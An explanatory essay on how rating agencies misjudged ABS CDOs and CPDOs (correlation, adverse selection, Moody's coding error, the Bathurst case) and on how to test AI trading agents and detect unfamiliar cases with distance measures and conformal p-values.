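Pooling debts reduces risk when each debt can fail for its own reasons. A company can fail because its product flops or its managers steal, and these problems seldom hit a hundred companies at once. A mortgage tranche rests on thousands of loans, which issuers had already spread across the country because the agencies penalized concentrated pools. This removed most of the local risk and left mainly exposure to national conditions such as house prices, which combining a hundred tranches does little to reduce. The CDO group nonetheless gave credit for diversification a second time.

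For example, suppose a CDO holds a hundred BBB tranches, each from a different mortgage pool, and each tranche fails if its pool loses more than 10%. Suppose also that each pool's losses equal the national average plus a local deviation with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the national average is 6%, almost certainly none of the tranches fails. If it is 12%, about 98 of them fail.

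Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency were curious how often pairs of BBB mortgage tranches would default together. They applied a simple statistical model to pools of mortgages, spread the losses at random across separate deals, and found a default correlation of about 0.8. They thought their method crude, and ABS CDOs were not their responsibility at the time, so they never wrote the result up. At Moody's, Witt won approval for a study that would have examined the mortgage securities inside a few CDOs, but a contractual dispute kept him from buying the software. Moody's later replaced its correlation assumption with one two to three times as high.

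A full analysis would have been laborious, because an agency would have had to merge the loan data from every pool, simulate the payments through every mortgage deal and then through the CDO, and start again whenever a manager swapped one bond for another. But the agencies did analyse the underlying assets of one closely related product. When CDOs of corporate debt began to hold tranches of other corporate CDOs, the CDO groups merged the underlying companies into one list and ran the model on that. In that case, one group handled both layers. MacKenzie takes the contrast as evidence that the division of labor mattered and that the pursuit of fees cannot be the whole explanation.

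### What each error does to a senior tranche

The model those specialists used, by the probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek, is the simplest version of what the agencies' software did. It is called the one-factor Gaussian copula. Each bond has a hidden value

X = √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · e

where M is the state of the housing market, which all the bonds share, and e is luck peculiar to one bond. Both follow the standard normal distribution, or bell curve. A bond defaults when X falls below Φ⁻¹(p), where p is its default probability, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The higher the correlation ρ, the more a bond's fate depends on the market.

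In a very large pool, individual luck averages out, and M alone determines the share of bonds that default:

share defaulting = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ · M) / √(1 − ρ) )

Suppose that holders of a defaulted bond recover nothing, and that the senior tranche fails when more than K = 24% of the bonds default. Setting the share to K and solving for M gives the worst market the tranche can survive. The probability of a market worse than that is

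P(senior fails) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) · Φ⁻¹(K)) / √ρ )

With p = 5% and ρ = 0.3, the expression in the outer brackets is (−1.645 + 0.837 × 0.706) / 0.548 = −1.92, and the tranche fails with probability 2.7%. The table gives the result for other values.

| Default probability per bond | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 5.3% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 29% | 32% | 31% | 28% |

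Here ρ is the correlation between the bonds' hidden values, so it is larger than the default correlation in the earlier two-bond example. If two bonds each default 5% of the time, a ρ of 0.3 gives a default correlation of about 0.1.

As in the two-bond example, the correlation matters most when the bonds are fairly safe. For such bonds, an analyst who assumes a correlation of 0.1 when it is really 0.5 understates the senior tranche's risk about fiftyfold. When each bond has a 20% chance of default, the correlation hardly matters, because the expected share of defaults is already close to the 24% limit. If an analyst started with a default probability of 5% and a correlation of 0.3, correcting only the correlation, to 0.5, would raise the tranche's failure probability from 2.7% to 5.3%, whereas correcting only the default probability, to 20%, would raise it to 32%.

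The record suggests that the agencies underestimated both default probabilities and correlations. S&P's software assumed that 0.488% of BBB asset-backed securities would default within three years, but by July 2009, 56% of the BBB subprime bonds issued from 2005 to 2007 had defaulted. For A-rated bonds, the figures were 0.088% and 29%. If 0.488% were the right probability and the correlation were 0.3, the chance that more than 56% of a large pool would default would be about one in 2.7 million. With a correlation of 0.8, it would be about one in 660, which is still improbable enough to suggest that the default probability was too low as well. A single crash can't show how much each error contributed, since a highly correlated pool may have no defaults for decades and then have most of its bonds default in one year.

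Even people who expected mortgages to fail overlooked the correlation. A trading group at Morgan Stanley had bet $2 billion against BBB mortgage tranches. To cover the running cost of the bet, the group took on about $16 billion of exposure to AAA tranches of ABS CDOs between September 2006 and January 2007. Those CDOs consisted largely of the kind of BBB tranches the group was betting against. The group lost $9 billion. MacKenzie thinks the traders most likely assumed that anything rated AAA was far safer than BBB. A specialist in corporate correlation elsewhere in the bank would have seen the problem at once.

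### Choosing bonds against the model

The model assigned the same default probability to every bond of the same type and grade, but bonds within a grade differ. Suppose the bonds in one grade have default probabilities from 2% to 8%, averaging 5%. At a correlation of 0.3, an arranger who fills a CDO with the 8% bonds raises the senior tranche's chance of failure from 2.7% to 6.9%, while the model's estimate stays at 2.7%. This is adverse selection, in which the seller chooses the items that the buyer's test overvalues.

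A CDO's profit came from the gap between the interest it received and the interest it paid out, so arrangers naturally bought the highest-yielding bonds within each grade. Investors demand higher interest on bonds they consider riskier, so this strategy tended to bring in the riskiest bonds even if arrangers had no secret knowledge. Arrangers also designed their deals around the rating agencies' methods, which could have large quirks. Barnett-Hart cites an example by Mark Adelson, then an analyst at Nomura, from tables that S&P published in December 2005. A seven-year AA+ asset-backed bond had a default probability of 0.168%, while an AAA-rated CDO could have one of 0.285%. An arranger could in principle repackage that one bond as a CDO and qualify for AAA.

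Faltin-Traeger and Mayer (2012), in *Lemons and CDOs*, matched the contents of 528 CDOs, issued from 2005 to 2007 and covered by two bond insurers, with a database of more than 84,000 asset-backed securities. Bonds that went into CDOs paid higher interest from the start, and the rating agencies later downgraded them at least twice as severely as other bonds with the same initial rating. After the researchers controlled for yield and other visible characteristics, the downgrades were still 50% to 100% more severe, so a careful buyer would have struggled to spot the bad bonds from published data.

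Barnett-Hart, who found a similar gap for subprime bonds, suggests that the agencies may have watched bonds inside CDOs more closely and so downgraded them more. That could explain earlier downgrades, but probably not ones twice as severe. The comparison is weaker for the BBB subprime tranches of 2005 and 2006, because CDOs bought about 90% of them, so few were left outside.

Selection was easier still in synthetic CDOs, which sold insurance on bonds, through contracts called credit default swaps, instead of holding them. An arranger could include any bond without buying it, and several CDOs could insure the same one. The buyers of the insurance often wanted the bonds to fail. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged Goldman Sachs with misleading investors about one such deal, Abacus 2007-AC1, and Goldman paid $550 million to settle. Though notorious, the Abacus deals were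 not far from ordinary practice. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer examined 14 of them and found that their bonds, for a given rating and yield, did somewhat better than those in the average CDO, though still much worse than equivalent bonds outside CDOs. With more controls, the Abacus bonds did worse than the CDO average.

### A recognition test

An ABS CDO would pass checks that look at one part at a time, so an analyst has to ask separately what is new in the parts, their combination, the supplier's motives and the use of the result. By about 2005, the answers would have looked like this.

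| What is new in... | ABS CDOs | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The parts? | Mortgage bonds with few defaults, but on newer kinds of loan | The only recession since subprime lending grew large had come while house prices were rising |
| The combination? | A hundred tranches exposed to the same housing slump | The 0.3 matched a figure for companies; Fitch used 0.55 |
| The supplier's motives? | Arrangers profited from the highest yields within a grade | Bonds offered for CDOs paid more than others with the same grade |
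| The use? | A grade meant for investors became an input to another model | CDOs were displacing the investors who used to check the loans |

The last row matters because those earlier investors checked the loans in ways the rating did not. Buyers of BBB tranches often asked for the loan tapes, took up to a week to study them, and could refuse a deal until the issuer replaced loans they disliked. By 2005 or 2006, the CDO managers who took their place often had less than a day to review a deal, so ratings that had worked reasonably well alongside the buyers' own inspection were now used without it.

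Almost any deal is new in some respect, so the test also needs a way to tell which differences matter. One way is to find the assumptions that the record for this kind of instrument doesn't support, and vary each across the values that can't be ruled out. If the grade stays the same, a note on the file may be enough. If it changes, the analyst should treat the instrument as new, however ordinary its parts. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.3 would have made CDOs of BBB mortgage tranches unprofitable to build. A value of 0.5 was plausible, since Fitch was using a similar number.

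The method depends on choosing a sensible range of correlations, which is harder to do in advance. In 2003, Adelson warned that ratings of both asset-backed securities and CDOs understated correlation, yet his examples of high correlation ranged only from 0.25 to 0.4. An analyst who relied on those values would have tested S&P's number against a range that barely exceeded it. Someone must also be responsible for asking about correlation, and the specialists who correctly found 0.8 were not responsible for the product.

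### New instruments reached through trusted tools

An agent can meet the same problem when it uses the output of one tool as the input to another. Suppose someone offers a fund's bond-trading agent a note backed by tranches of loans to data centers. One tool returns an A rating for each tranche, another summarizes the offering document, and a third calculates the note's risk using correlations estimated from listed companies. Every call succeeds, and a statistical detector that compared each input with past inputs might find nothing odd. The agent then proposes buying the note.

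The four questions apply to this chain almost unchanged. The tranches are new parts if the ratings tool has no history of defaults on such loans. The combination is new because the same few technology companies may rent space in most of the data centers, so the tranches could fail together. The supplier's motives matter if the seller can run a similar agent and redraft the note until that agent approves it. The use is new if the ratings tool was built to inform a human analyst but its output now goes straight into a calculation.

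An agent can also count the same evidence twice when its tools agree. If the rating and the summary both rest on the issuer's own document, they amount to one source, and an agent that becomes more confident because they match repeats the CDO groups' mistake with diversification. The firm can reduce this risk by requiring each tool to return, with its answer, the date and origin of the data and the kinds of case the tool has been tested on. A program outside the language model can then stop the trade when those details are missing or do not cover the instrument. This is a stronger safeguard than leaving the decision to the agent, which may judge novelty from the same summaries that hid it.

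The firm can also have the agent open a few of the underlying tranches and read the original loan records. If 30% of the tranches have a defect, a random sample of five has an 83% chance of including at least one defective tranche. If only 5% have it, the sample will miss it about three times in four. If all the tranches share a dependence, such as the same main tenant, the agent can find it in the records of any two, provided its instructions tell it to compare them.

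## Testing a model on a new instrument before using it: the CPDO

Everyone knew the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO) was a new instrument. The Dutch bank ABN Amro invented it in about April 2006, and no rating agency had a record of how such notes performed. S&P rated the first one AAA on August 29, and Moody's first rated a CPDO Aaa in September. The first CPDO default came in November 2007, and few of the notes, if any, were still running by the end of 2008.

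The agencies knew the CPDO was new, but they did not test their models properly on it. Two sources show what a proper test would have found. After a group of local councils sued over their losses, the Australian judge Jagot (2012) reconstructed S&P's rating input by input in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)*. *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations* (Gordy and Willemann, 2010) checked the models of both agencies against market prices.

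### How the note makes and loses money

A CPDO investor lends money for ten years to a company set up for the purpose. The company pays LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, plus up to two percentage points. It keeps the money in cash, which earns roughly LIBOR, and makes the rest by selling insurance against default on 250 investment-grade companies. It sells this insurance through credit default swaps, split equally between two indices, the North American CDX and the European iTraxx. Traders quote the annual price of the insurance, called the spread, in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

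Suppose investors put in $10 million and the arranger takes a 1% fee. The contract lets the manager sell insurance on up to 15 times the principal, or $150 million. At a spread of 36 basis points, that brings in $540,000 a year. The extra interest costs $200,000 and running fees of 0.6% cost $60,000, which leaves $280,000. If one of the 250 companies defaults and its creditors recover 40%, the loss is $360,000, more than a year's surplus.

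Changes in the spread are more dangerous. Every six months the indices drop companies that have fallen below investment grade, and the manager closes the old contracts and opens new ones. If spreads have risen, closing the old contracts costs money, because the same insurance has become more expensive. The contracts run for about five years, so a rise of 10 basis points costs roughly 4.5 × 0.10% of $150 million, or $675,000. The new contracts then bring in an extra $150,000 a year, so the company gradually earns the loss back, and does so much faster if spreads fall again. The strategy relies on spreads returning to their average, which is called mean reversion.

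A formula sets the leverage:

leverage = multiplier × (present value of all future payments − current net asset value) / (index spread × years remaining)

The shortfall is the numerator, so leverage rises after losses, up to the cap of 15. ABN Amro itself compared this to doubling the stake after each loss, by which you can usually "bet yourself out of the hole". The notes in the Australian case started at the cap and stayed there, so they could not increase leverage after losses.

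A CPDO can end early in two ways. In a cash-in, the assets grow enough to cover every remaining payment, and the manager closes the swaps and holds cash until maturity. In a cash-out, the assets fall to 10% of the principal, and the manager closes the swaps and returns what is left. In the example, a sudden rise in spreads of about 130 basis points would cause a cash-out even if no company defaulted. For this reason, Cont and Jessen (2012), in *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations (CPDOs)*, argue that the CPDO is a bet on the path of spreads and that a credit rating describes its risk poorly.

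### A model borrowed from the arranger

To rate a CPDO, S&P simulated about 100,000 possible ten-year histories. The note could be rated AAA if it failed to pay in full in fewer than 0.728% of them, or about 728 runs.

S&P had no model of its own for the CPDO. It modified one that ABN Amro had built for an earlier product, the Dynamic Participation Note, and was still using that model at the end of October 2006, after publishing three CPDO ratings. ABN Amro knew S&P's methods well, because S&P had rated its other products and two of its staff had come from S&P. ABN Amro could run the test in advance and look for inputs that would pass.

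In the model, the spread S wanders around a long-run average:

d(log S) = κ(θ − log S) dt + σ dW

Here θ is the average of log S, κ is the speed of mean reversion, σ is the volatility and dW is a random shock. S&P set κ at 0.4, so a third of any gap from the average closes within a year. The other inputs were the starting spread, the rate of company defaults and a roll-down benefit of 7%. The roll-down benefit arises because insurance for four and a half years usually costs less than insurance for five, so a manager who closes a six-month-old contract normally makes a small profit.

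In the simulations the CPDO became safer as average spreads rose, which should have worried anyone who saw it, because higher spreads mean that investors expect more defaults. The Dynamic Participation Note, on the same model, became riskier. Part of the explanation may be that the model did not link spreads to defaults, so higher spreads brought in more income without causing more defaults. Jagot could not determine whether the fault lay in the model or in the trading strategy. At least one person at S&P thought that ABN Amro had in effect "gamed" the model, intentionally or not.

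S&P first proposed a volatility of 35% for the CPDO, the figure it had used for the leveraged super senior note, another leveraged product on the same indices. It had also estimated the average spread at 72 basis points. With ABN Amro's other inputs, either number ruled out a AAA rating. ABN Amro argued for a volatility of 25% and an average spread of 100 basis points, and told S&P in five written messages that the indices' actual volatility had been 15%. The correct figure was 28% or 29%, but S&P never calculated it.

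S&P's rating committee objected to the average spread of 100 because spreads had been at or below 40 for some time. It chose an average of 40 for the first year and 80 for the other nine. To match these calmer conditions, it lowered the volatility to 15%, which it believed was the historical figure. The committee's attempt to be cautious about the average spread thus led to an error in the volatility.

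The equation gives the effect of that error. In the long run, log S has a standard deviation of σ/√(2κ), which is 0.17 at a volatility of 15% and 0.31 at 28%. If the typical spread is 80 basis points, on about one day in 44 the spread will be above 112 basis points at 15% volatility and above 150 at 28%.

### Four changes that broke the rating

The table gives the inputs for which Jagot reports what happens when an analyst changes one and leaves the others alone.

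| Input | S&P's value | Alternative | Rating with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | 15% | 25%, still below the actual 28% | Not AAA |
| Time at the low average spread of 40 basis points | One year | Two years | Not AAA |
| Starting spread | 36 basis points | 31.85, the market level when S&P rated the second note | Not AAA |
| Roll-down benefit | 7% | None | Below investment grade |

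S&P knew about the second row when it chose its base case. Jagot found no rational basis for preferring one year to two, except that the one-year case passed.

The roll-down row shows how much the grade depended on one assumption. S&P's limit for BBB was a default rate of 7.1%, according to the table that Cont and Jessen reproduce, so removing the benefit raised the modelled rate about tenfold or more. Jagot considered the 7% assumption defensible on its own, but S&P had left out an opposing cost. When a company's credit weakens without a default, its spread rises, and the manager takes a loss on closing the contract. Other agencies allowed for this. Several investors asked ABN Amro whether S&P had done so, and the bank decided not to pass the question on, fearing it would open "a can of worms".

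S&P could have checked the starting spread just by looking at the market. It modelled the second note, Rembrandt 2006-2, in early August at 36 basis points and published the rating on September 5, when the index stood at 31.85. ABN Amro already thought that AAA would be "borderline" at 35, but said nothing. At a volatility of 28%, the index typically moves about 8% in a month, while a fall from 36 to 35 is less than 3%. Ordinary market movement between the modelling and the announcement could therefore invalidate the rating.

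By October 10, S&P knew that the lower spreads ruled out AAA for the standard note, and it had decided to raise its volatility assumption to 25%. On October 31 it nevertheless gave AAA to a third note, Rembrandt 2006-3, when the index was at 29.40. It treated the note as a copy of the second one and ran no simulations. A senior analyst who had worked on the CPDO ratings wrote that "they had nothing to do with the model!" Commercial pressure may explain some of this, but the agencies' motives are a separate dispute.

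### What the data could show in August 2006

Gordy, of the Federal Reserve Board, and Willemann, of Barclays Capital, used a simple check that needs no simulation. For each day they took the actual log spread, subtracted the value that S&P's equation predicted using the previous observation, and divided by the predicted standard deviation. If the equation is right, the results follow a bell curve with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis 3. Kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from a few extreme days.

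Gordy and Willemann used a volatility of 25%, which S&P had adopted by then, and 770 days of data from June 22, 2004 to June 13, 2007, before the crisis. The shocks had a variance of 1.91 and a kurtosis of 14.39. Since variance is the square of volatility, the shocks were √1.91 = 1.38 times as large as they should have been, and 1.38 × 25% is about 35%. With a volatility of 35%, the variance passed the test, but the kurtosis still failed by a wide margin. S&P had originally used 35% for the leveraged super senior note.

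This sample includes almost ten months of data from after S&P rated the first CPDO. A tester in August 2006 would have had about 26 months of prices for both indices (about 550 trading days), including the spring of 2005, when downgrades of Ford and General Motors upset the credit markets. The tester would probably have found an average volatility close to the 29% that ABN Amro calculated in October 2006.

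If the assumed volatility is 15% and actual volatility is 28%, the shocks have a variance of (28/15)², or about 3.5. If extreme days were as frequent as in the longer sample, the standard error on that estimate would be roughly 0.5, which would rule out a true value of 1. If the assumed volatility is 25%, the variance is only 1.25, with a standard error of 0.2, which is weak evidence that the assumption is too low. The tester could therefore have rejected 15% in an afternoon, but could not have proved that 25% was too low. Rejecting 15% would have been enough, because the note was no longer AAA at 25%.

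Older prices were also relevant. The indices did not exist in 2002, but swaps on individual companies did, and Gordy and Willemann averaged their spreads by rating. On October 10, 2002, the average spread was 99 basis points for companies rated A and 236 for those rated Baa, Moody's name for BBB. The indices consisted mostly of such companies, so an equivalent index would probably have been between those figures, at least about three times the indices' 2006 level.

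Moody's model simulated a separate spread for each rating grade. Moody's set the correlation between movements in A and Baa spreads at 0.08, but Gordy and Willemann measured 0.39 in the 2001–2003 prices. A low correlation makes the index look less volatile, because a fall in one grade's spread more often offsets a rise in another's.

Gordy and Willemann tested S&P's model with better inputs. They started the index at 31.6 basis points, its level on March 20, 2007, set the volatility at 25% and the average at 40 basis points, and simulated 10 million one-year paths. No path went above 102 basis points. The real index reached 73.2 by the end of July and 144.5 on February 20, 2008. Under the model's equation, a spread of 144.5 after a year is about seven standard deviations above the expected value.

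Raising the volatility to 35% only brings this down to about five standard deviations, or odds of one in several million. With an honest recalculation of volatility, the CPDO would therefore have lost its AAA rating, but the model still would not have predicted the crash. To give the crash a realistic probability, a modeler would have needed to let volatility change over time, as Gordy and Willemann recommend. They accept that a model from 2006 might reasonably have missed late 2008, but they are more critical of a model that missed late 2007, when spreads were comparable to those of 2002.

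Their reconstruction of the first CPDO was worth 107.5% of par in June 2007, 14% on March 14, 2008 and 83% seven weeks later, and it cashed out on November 20. S&P kept the real note at AAA until February 2008. On March 10, when the reconstructed note was worth about 14% of par, S&P lowered the rating to BBB−, which was still investment grade.

### Agencies that disagreed, and a coding error

Some experts objected before the losses began. In April 2007 Fitch's derivatives arm published a study concluding that the first CPDOs deserved neither AAA nor AA. "These deals wouldn't survive in high investment-grade stresses," Stefan Bund, who co-wrote the study, told the magazine Risk in *Derivative Fitch criticises first-generation CPDOs*. Fitch had not rated the notes, so it lost no business by criticising them, and it had some interest in embarrassing its rivals. But its criticism rested on published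 stress tests that anyone could repeat.

The same month, the Canadian agency DBRS found that a modeler using reasonable assumptions and the available data could justify AAA and BBB equally well, as Gordy and Willemann report. On S&P's scale, BBB implies ten times the default probability of AAA. An agency that accepted this finding could have published the range or declined to rate. DBRS announced a "careful and measured approach" until it was more comfortable with the product. "It's making it very challenging to get deals done," a bank structurer complained in GlobalCapital's *Rating changes irk CPDO issuers*.

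The ECB's *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations* (June 2007) described the strategy as appealing as long as spreads reverted to normal. It warned that a lasting rise in spreads would hit when leverage was at its maximum, which is what then happened.

Cont and Jessen later built a much simpler model, which treats the index as a single pool with one overall default rate. With inputs from 2004–2007, it gave the CPDO a default probability of 1.8%, or A+ on S&P's scale. But in the same simulations, the chance of a cash-out was only 0.04%, and the average loss in a default was 3.5% of principal, while real investors lost about 90%. The model gave reason to doubt the AAA rating but described the disaster poorly, probably because its inputs came from the same quiet years.

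The CPDO model that Moody's built in the summer of 2006 contained a programming mistake. According to a 2010 report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the mistake was found in January 2007, after an American investment bank's model gave different output for the same deal. Moody's asked an analyst in New York to explain the difference, and the analyst traced it to the code. The error had raised the model's output by 1.5 to 3.5 notches for eleven CPDOs worth just under $1 billion, and Moody's had already published ratings for all eleven.

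Moody's corrected the code on February 12 but did not change the ratings. One committee member had written that he would rather accept gentler assumptions than allow "a hint that the model has a bug". In April the committee voted not to downgrade, partly to protect the firm's reputation and partly to avoid confirming a competitor's criticism. Moody's began downgrading in January 2008, citing market conditions without mentioning the error. The *Financial Times* revealed the error that May.

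The newspaper also reported that while correcting the code, Moody's made two other changes to the model that offset the correction's effect on the ratings. A law firm that Moody's hired found that the committee had not changed the method to mask the error. IBTimes' *Moody's takes disciplinary action after CPDO ratings review* reported that Moody's concluded the eleven notes should have started at Aa. In September 2008 Moody's announced a second coding error, this time in the model that monitored existing notes.

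The bug mattered less than it might appear. Gordy and Willemann removed the suspected changes from Moody's model, and in 20 million simulated paths the spreads for the three grades still never rose together to the levels of November 2007. In March 2007, after correcting the code, Moody's gave Aaa to a CPDO that insured only financial companies. It cashed out eight months later, though an Aaa grade implies odds of less than one in 250,000 of a default within a year. Moody's had not downgraded any of the four companies that Gordy and Willemann could identify. The model assumed that a company's spread depends on its rating, so it could not represent investors losing confidence in a company before Moody's did.

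### The Australian judgment and the appeal

Local Government Financial Services, an Australian firm that took deposits from councils, bought A$45 million of Rembrandt 2006-3 and resold about A$16 million of it to councils in New South Wales. When the notes cashed out in October 2008, the councils got back less than 10% of their money. Thirteen of them sued, and in November 2012 Jagot held S&P, ABN Amro and the reseller liable.

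According to the judgment, the experts on both sides agreed that a competent agency had to test the note by modelling it under two ranges of conditions, those it could reasonably expect and those that were exceptional but plausible. Opinions could differ about where each range ended. Jagot found that S&P had covered neither range, because its volatility figure did not belong in either and it had stressed only the default rate among its main inputs. She also held that the AAA rating not only expressed S&P's opinion to investors but also implied that S&P had reached it carefully and on reasonable grounds.

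S&P answered that a rating is an opinion, not advice. At the trial it warned of "a flood of claims by disappointed investors" (Mondaq, 2012). After the ruling it rejected "any suggestion our opinions were inappropriate" (Euromoney, *Australian CPDO court ruling unlikely to inflict wider damage on rating industry*). On appeal its lawyer argued that business would be "virtually impossible" if agencies were liable whenever a rated investment failed (Carrier Management, 2014).

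The three appeal judges upheld the findings against S&P and ABN Amro on June 6, 2014. By then S&P accepted that the rating was flawed, according to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals*. The judges addressed the worry about endless claims by holding that S&P owed a duty of care only to investors in these notes, and only in forming and expressing its opinion of their credit risk. The councils had no other information about creditworthiness and could not repeat the analysis. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* (2015), the original ruling is believed to be the first judgment against a rating agency for negligence or misleading conduct.

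Jagot split the councils' losses equally among the three defendants, but the appeal judges ruled that the law did not allow a split for one of the claims. The councils could therefore recover the full amount from any of the three, as Mondaq's *Full Federal Court upholds landmark judgment* explains.

S&P's argument has some force against holding a rating agency liable for every failed investment, because even a careful agency will sometimes give a high grade to something that defaults. But the councils won because S&P had skipped work it could have done in August 2006.

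### Five tests, in order

That work consists of five tests. It makes sense to start with the easiest, which checks the inputs, because a wrong input spoils every later result. Each test can be adapted for an AI agent, though the adapted versions are not an established procedure. Suppose the fund whose agent trades ordinary corporate bonds wants to use it for convertible bonds, which the holder can exchange for the issuer's shares. Nobody has tested the agent on convertible bonds.

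The first test is to recompute every number that an interested party supplied, using current data. S&P needed to calculate one volatility from public prices and look up one spread on the day of the rating. The fund's vendor might claim that the agent makes mistakes on 4% of convertible bonds. The fund can have its own analysts check the agent's work on 50 new cases. If the agent gets six wrong, the claim is doubtful, because a true rate of 4% would produce six or more errors only about 1.4% of the time. The fund also has to test the version it will deploy, or it will repeat S&P's mistake of rating September's note using August's spread.

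Next, the tester varies each input, as in the recognition test for ABS CDOs, but writes down the range to try before seeing any results. If S&P's committee had decided in advance that low spreads might last one to three years, it could not have stopped at one year. The direction of each effect matters as well as its size. If a note gets safer as credit conditions worsen, that needs an explanation before anyone rates the note.

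An agent's inputs are mostly documents and instructions, so the fund can test it by rewording the request, reordering the files, or supplying a day-old price. It can run each version ten times, since a language model may answer differently on each run. None of these changes should alter the decision much. The fund can then double the issuer's debt in the accounts. If that makes the agent more likely to buy, the agent has a problem like the CPDO model's.

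The third test is to find the smallest change that turns a pass into a failure, then ask how often changes of that size occur in practice. For the CPDO, the answer was a drop of a few percent in the starting spread, which happens in an ordinary month. To test the agent this way, the fund can take cases the agent handles correctly and have a person or a second program edit them a little at a time until it fails. The agent might, for example, miss the issuer's right to repay the bond early whenever that clause is in an appendix. If a third of real offering documents put the clause there, the agent isn't ready, even if its average score is high.

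Comparing sister products means finding the closest product the organization already handles and asking the organization to justify every difference. S&P assumed a volatility of 35% for one product and 15% for another, on the same two indices in the same year. The fund may find a similar mismatch between its options traders and the agent's pricing tool. If the traders assume a volatility of 45% for a company's shares and the tool uses 25%, the tool will value a five-year right to convert at a little over half the traders' figure. Either one of the two numbers is wrong, or someone can write down the reason for the difference.

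The last and most expensive check is to compare the model with a rival, which is only worth having if it is independent. Moody's found its bug by comparing its model with one written by somebody else, but four months and a dozen ratings too late. S&P could have learned little from agreeing with ABN Amro, because both were running versions of the same model. For the agent, the rival can be a system from another developer or a human analyst, as long as the rival doesn't see the agent's answer first.

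Suppose the agent and its rival are each wrong on 10% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 1% of cases, and comparing answers will expose nine in ten of the agent's mistakes. If half of the errors are shared, both will be wrong on 5%, and the comparison may miss half of the agent's mistakes. Language models trained on much the same text are likely to share some errors, much as Cont and Jessen's model used the same calm data from 2004–2007 as the models it was checking. For a convertible bond, a trader who remembers the last time that market froze may therefore be a better rival than another language model.

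## Detecting unfamiliar cases while a model or agent is running

The tests that would have exposed the flaws in the CPDO ratings take skilled people days, so an organization can run them once per product. A model in daily use may receive thousands of cases, most of them ordinary. Nobody can give each one the recognition test an analyst would apply to an ABS CDO, so software has to pick out the few that need a closer look.

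Statisticians and computer scientists have built many detectors for unfamiliar cases. Most give stranger cases higher scores and raise an alarm when a score passes a threshold. The detectors differ mainly in what they require. Some need only a list of rules, while others need reference data, a whole batch of cases, several models, or the eventual outcomes.

### Rules about the case itself

The cheapest detector is a list of conditions that a program checks before the model runs. For a mortgage model in 2004, it could have been:

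flag the loan if n(type) < 500, or if any field lies outside its range in the development data

Here n(type) is the number of loans of that type that the modelers had. At a default rate of 5%, 500 loans contain about 25 defaults, and a rate estimated from them has a standard error of about a fifth of its value. An owner who wants more precision can raise the threshold. S&P's software already rejected loans whose data did not meet its criteria, so a count by loan type would have been a small addition.

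The rules for the fund's bond-trading agent can come from its scope statement. A program outside the language model can flag any type of security first sold after the training cut-off, any currency other than the US dollar, and any tool response with a field that did not appear in the tests.

Rules catch only the cases their writer thought of. An ABS CDO would have passed a list written for CDOs because its parts were familiar. Sellers can also choose the label. If an arranger calls a new structure a "senior secured note", the security-type field holds a familiar value and the rule does not flag it.

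### Distance from the reference data

A detector can catch oddities that nobody listed by measuring how far a case lies from past ones. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of the case's features and μ is the list of their averages in the reference data. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features move together. With only two features, the formula becomes

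d² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations from the average and r is the correlation.

For example, lenders might traditionally have asked weaker borrowers for larger down payments, so that credit scores and loan-to-value ratios had a correlation of 0.6. A loan with a score 1.2 standard deviations above average and a loan-to-value ratio 1.5 above has a d² of 2.4. If the score is 1.2 below average instead, d² is 9.1. When the features follow a bell curve, about 30% of past loans are at least as far out as the first loan, but only 1% are as far out as the second. Neither of the second loan's values is unusual by itself, but the combination of a weak borrower and a small down payment is, and Rajan and colleagues found their model's largest errors on loans with that combination.

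For images and text, x is usually a list of features that a neural network computes, and the detector measures the distance to the nearest class of training examples. This fails when the features leave out whatever makes the new case different. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks until it was right 95% of the time, then gave it photographs of dogs. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen new case is scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537, because features that separate cats from trucks and airplanes do little to separate cats from dogs.

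Irrelevant features can also obscure useful ones. In larger image models, Li and colleagues raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful directions in the feature data. But they needed examples of the new images to find those directions, and the best directions for one kind of new image worsened detection of other kinds. No distance calculation can use a variable that nobody collected, such as how carefully a lender checked the borrower.

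### P-values and false alarms

Real data seldom follow a bell curve, so a d² of 9.1 doesn't reliably mean "stranger than 99% of past cases". A conformal p-value avoids the problem by counting. The owner sets aside n reference cases that played no part in building the score, scores them all, and calculates for each new case

p = (1 + number of reference cases at least as strange) / (n + 1)

With 999 reference cases, of which four score at least as strange as the new one, the p-value is 5/1000, or 0.5%.

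The formula works because a new case from the same source as the reference cases is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a ranking by strangeness. Its chance of being among the five strangest is therefore 5 in 1,000. This holds for any score, but a bad score will give unfamiliar cases ordinary p-values too.

The chance that a case is new depends on how common new cases are, so a p-value of 0.5% does not mean a 99.5% chance that the case is new. If a program checks 10,000 cases, of which 10 are new, and flags every p-value of 1% or less, it will flag about 100 of the 9,990 familiar cases. If it also catches 8 of the new ones, only 8 of its 108 flags, or about 7%, are correct. At 20 minutes per flag, reviewers would spend 36 hours checking them. A threshold of 0.1% would cut the false alarms to about 10, but perhaps only four of the new cases would be unusual enough to be flagged.

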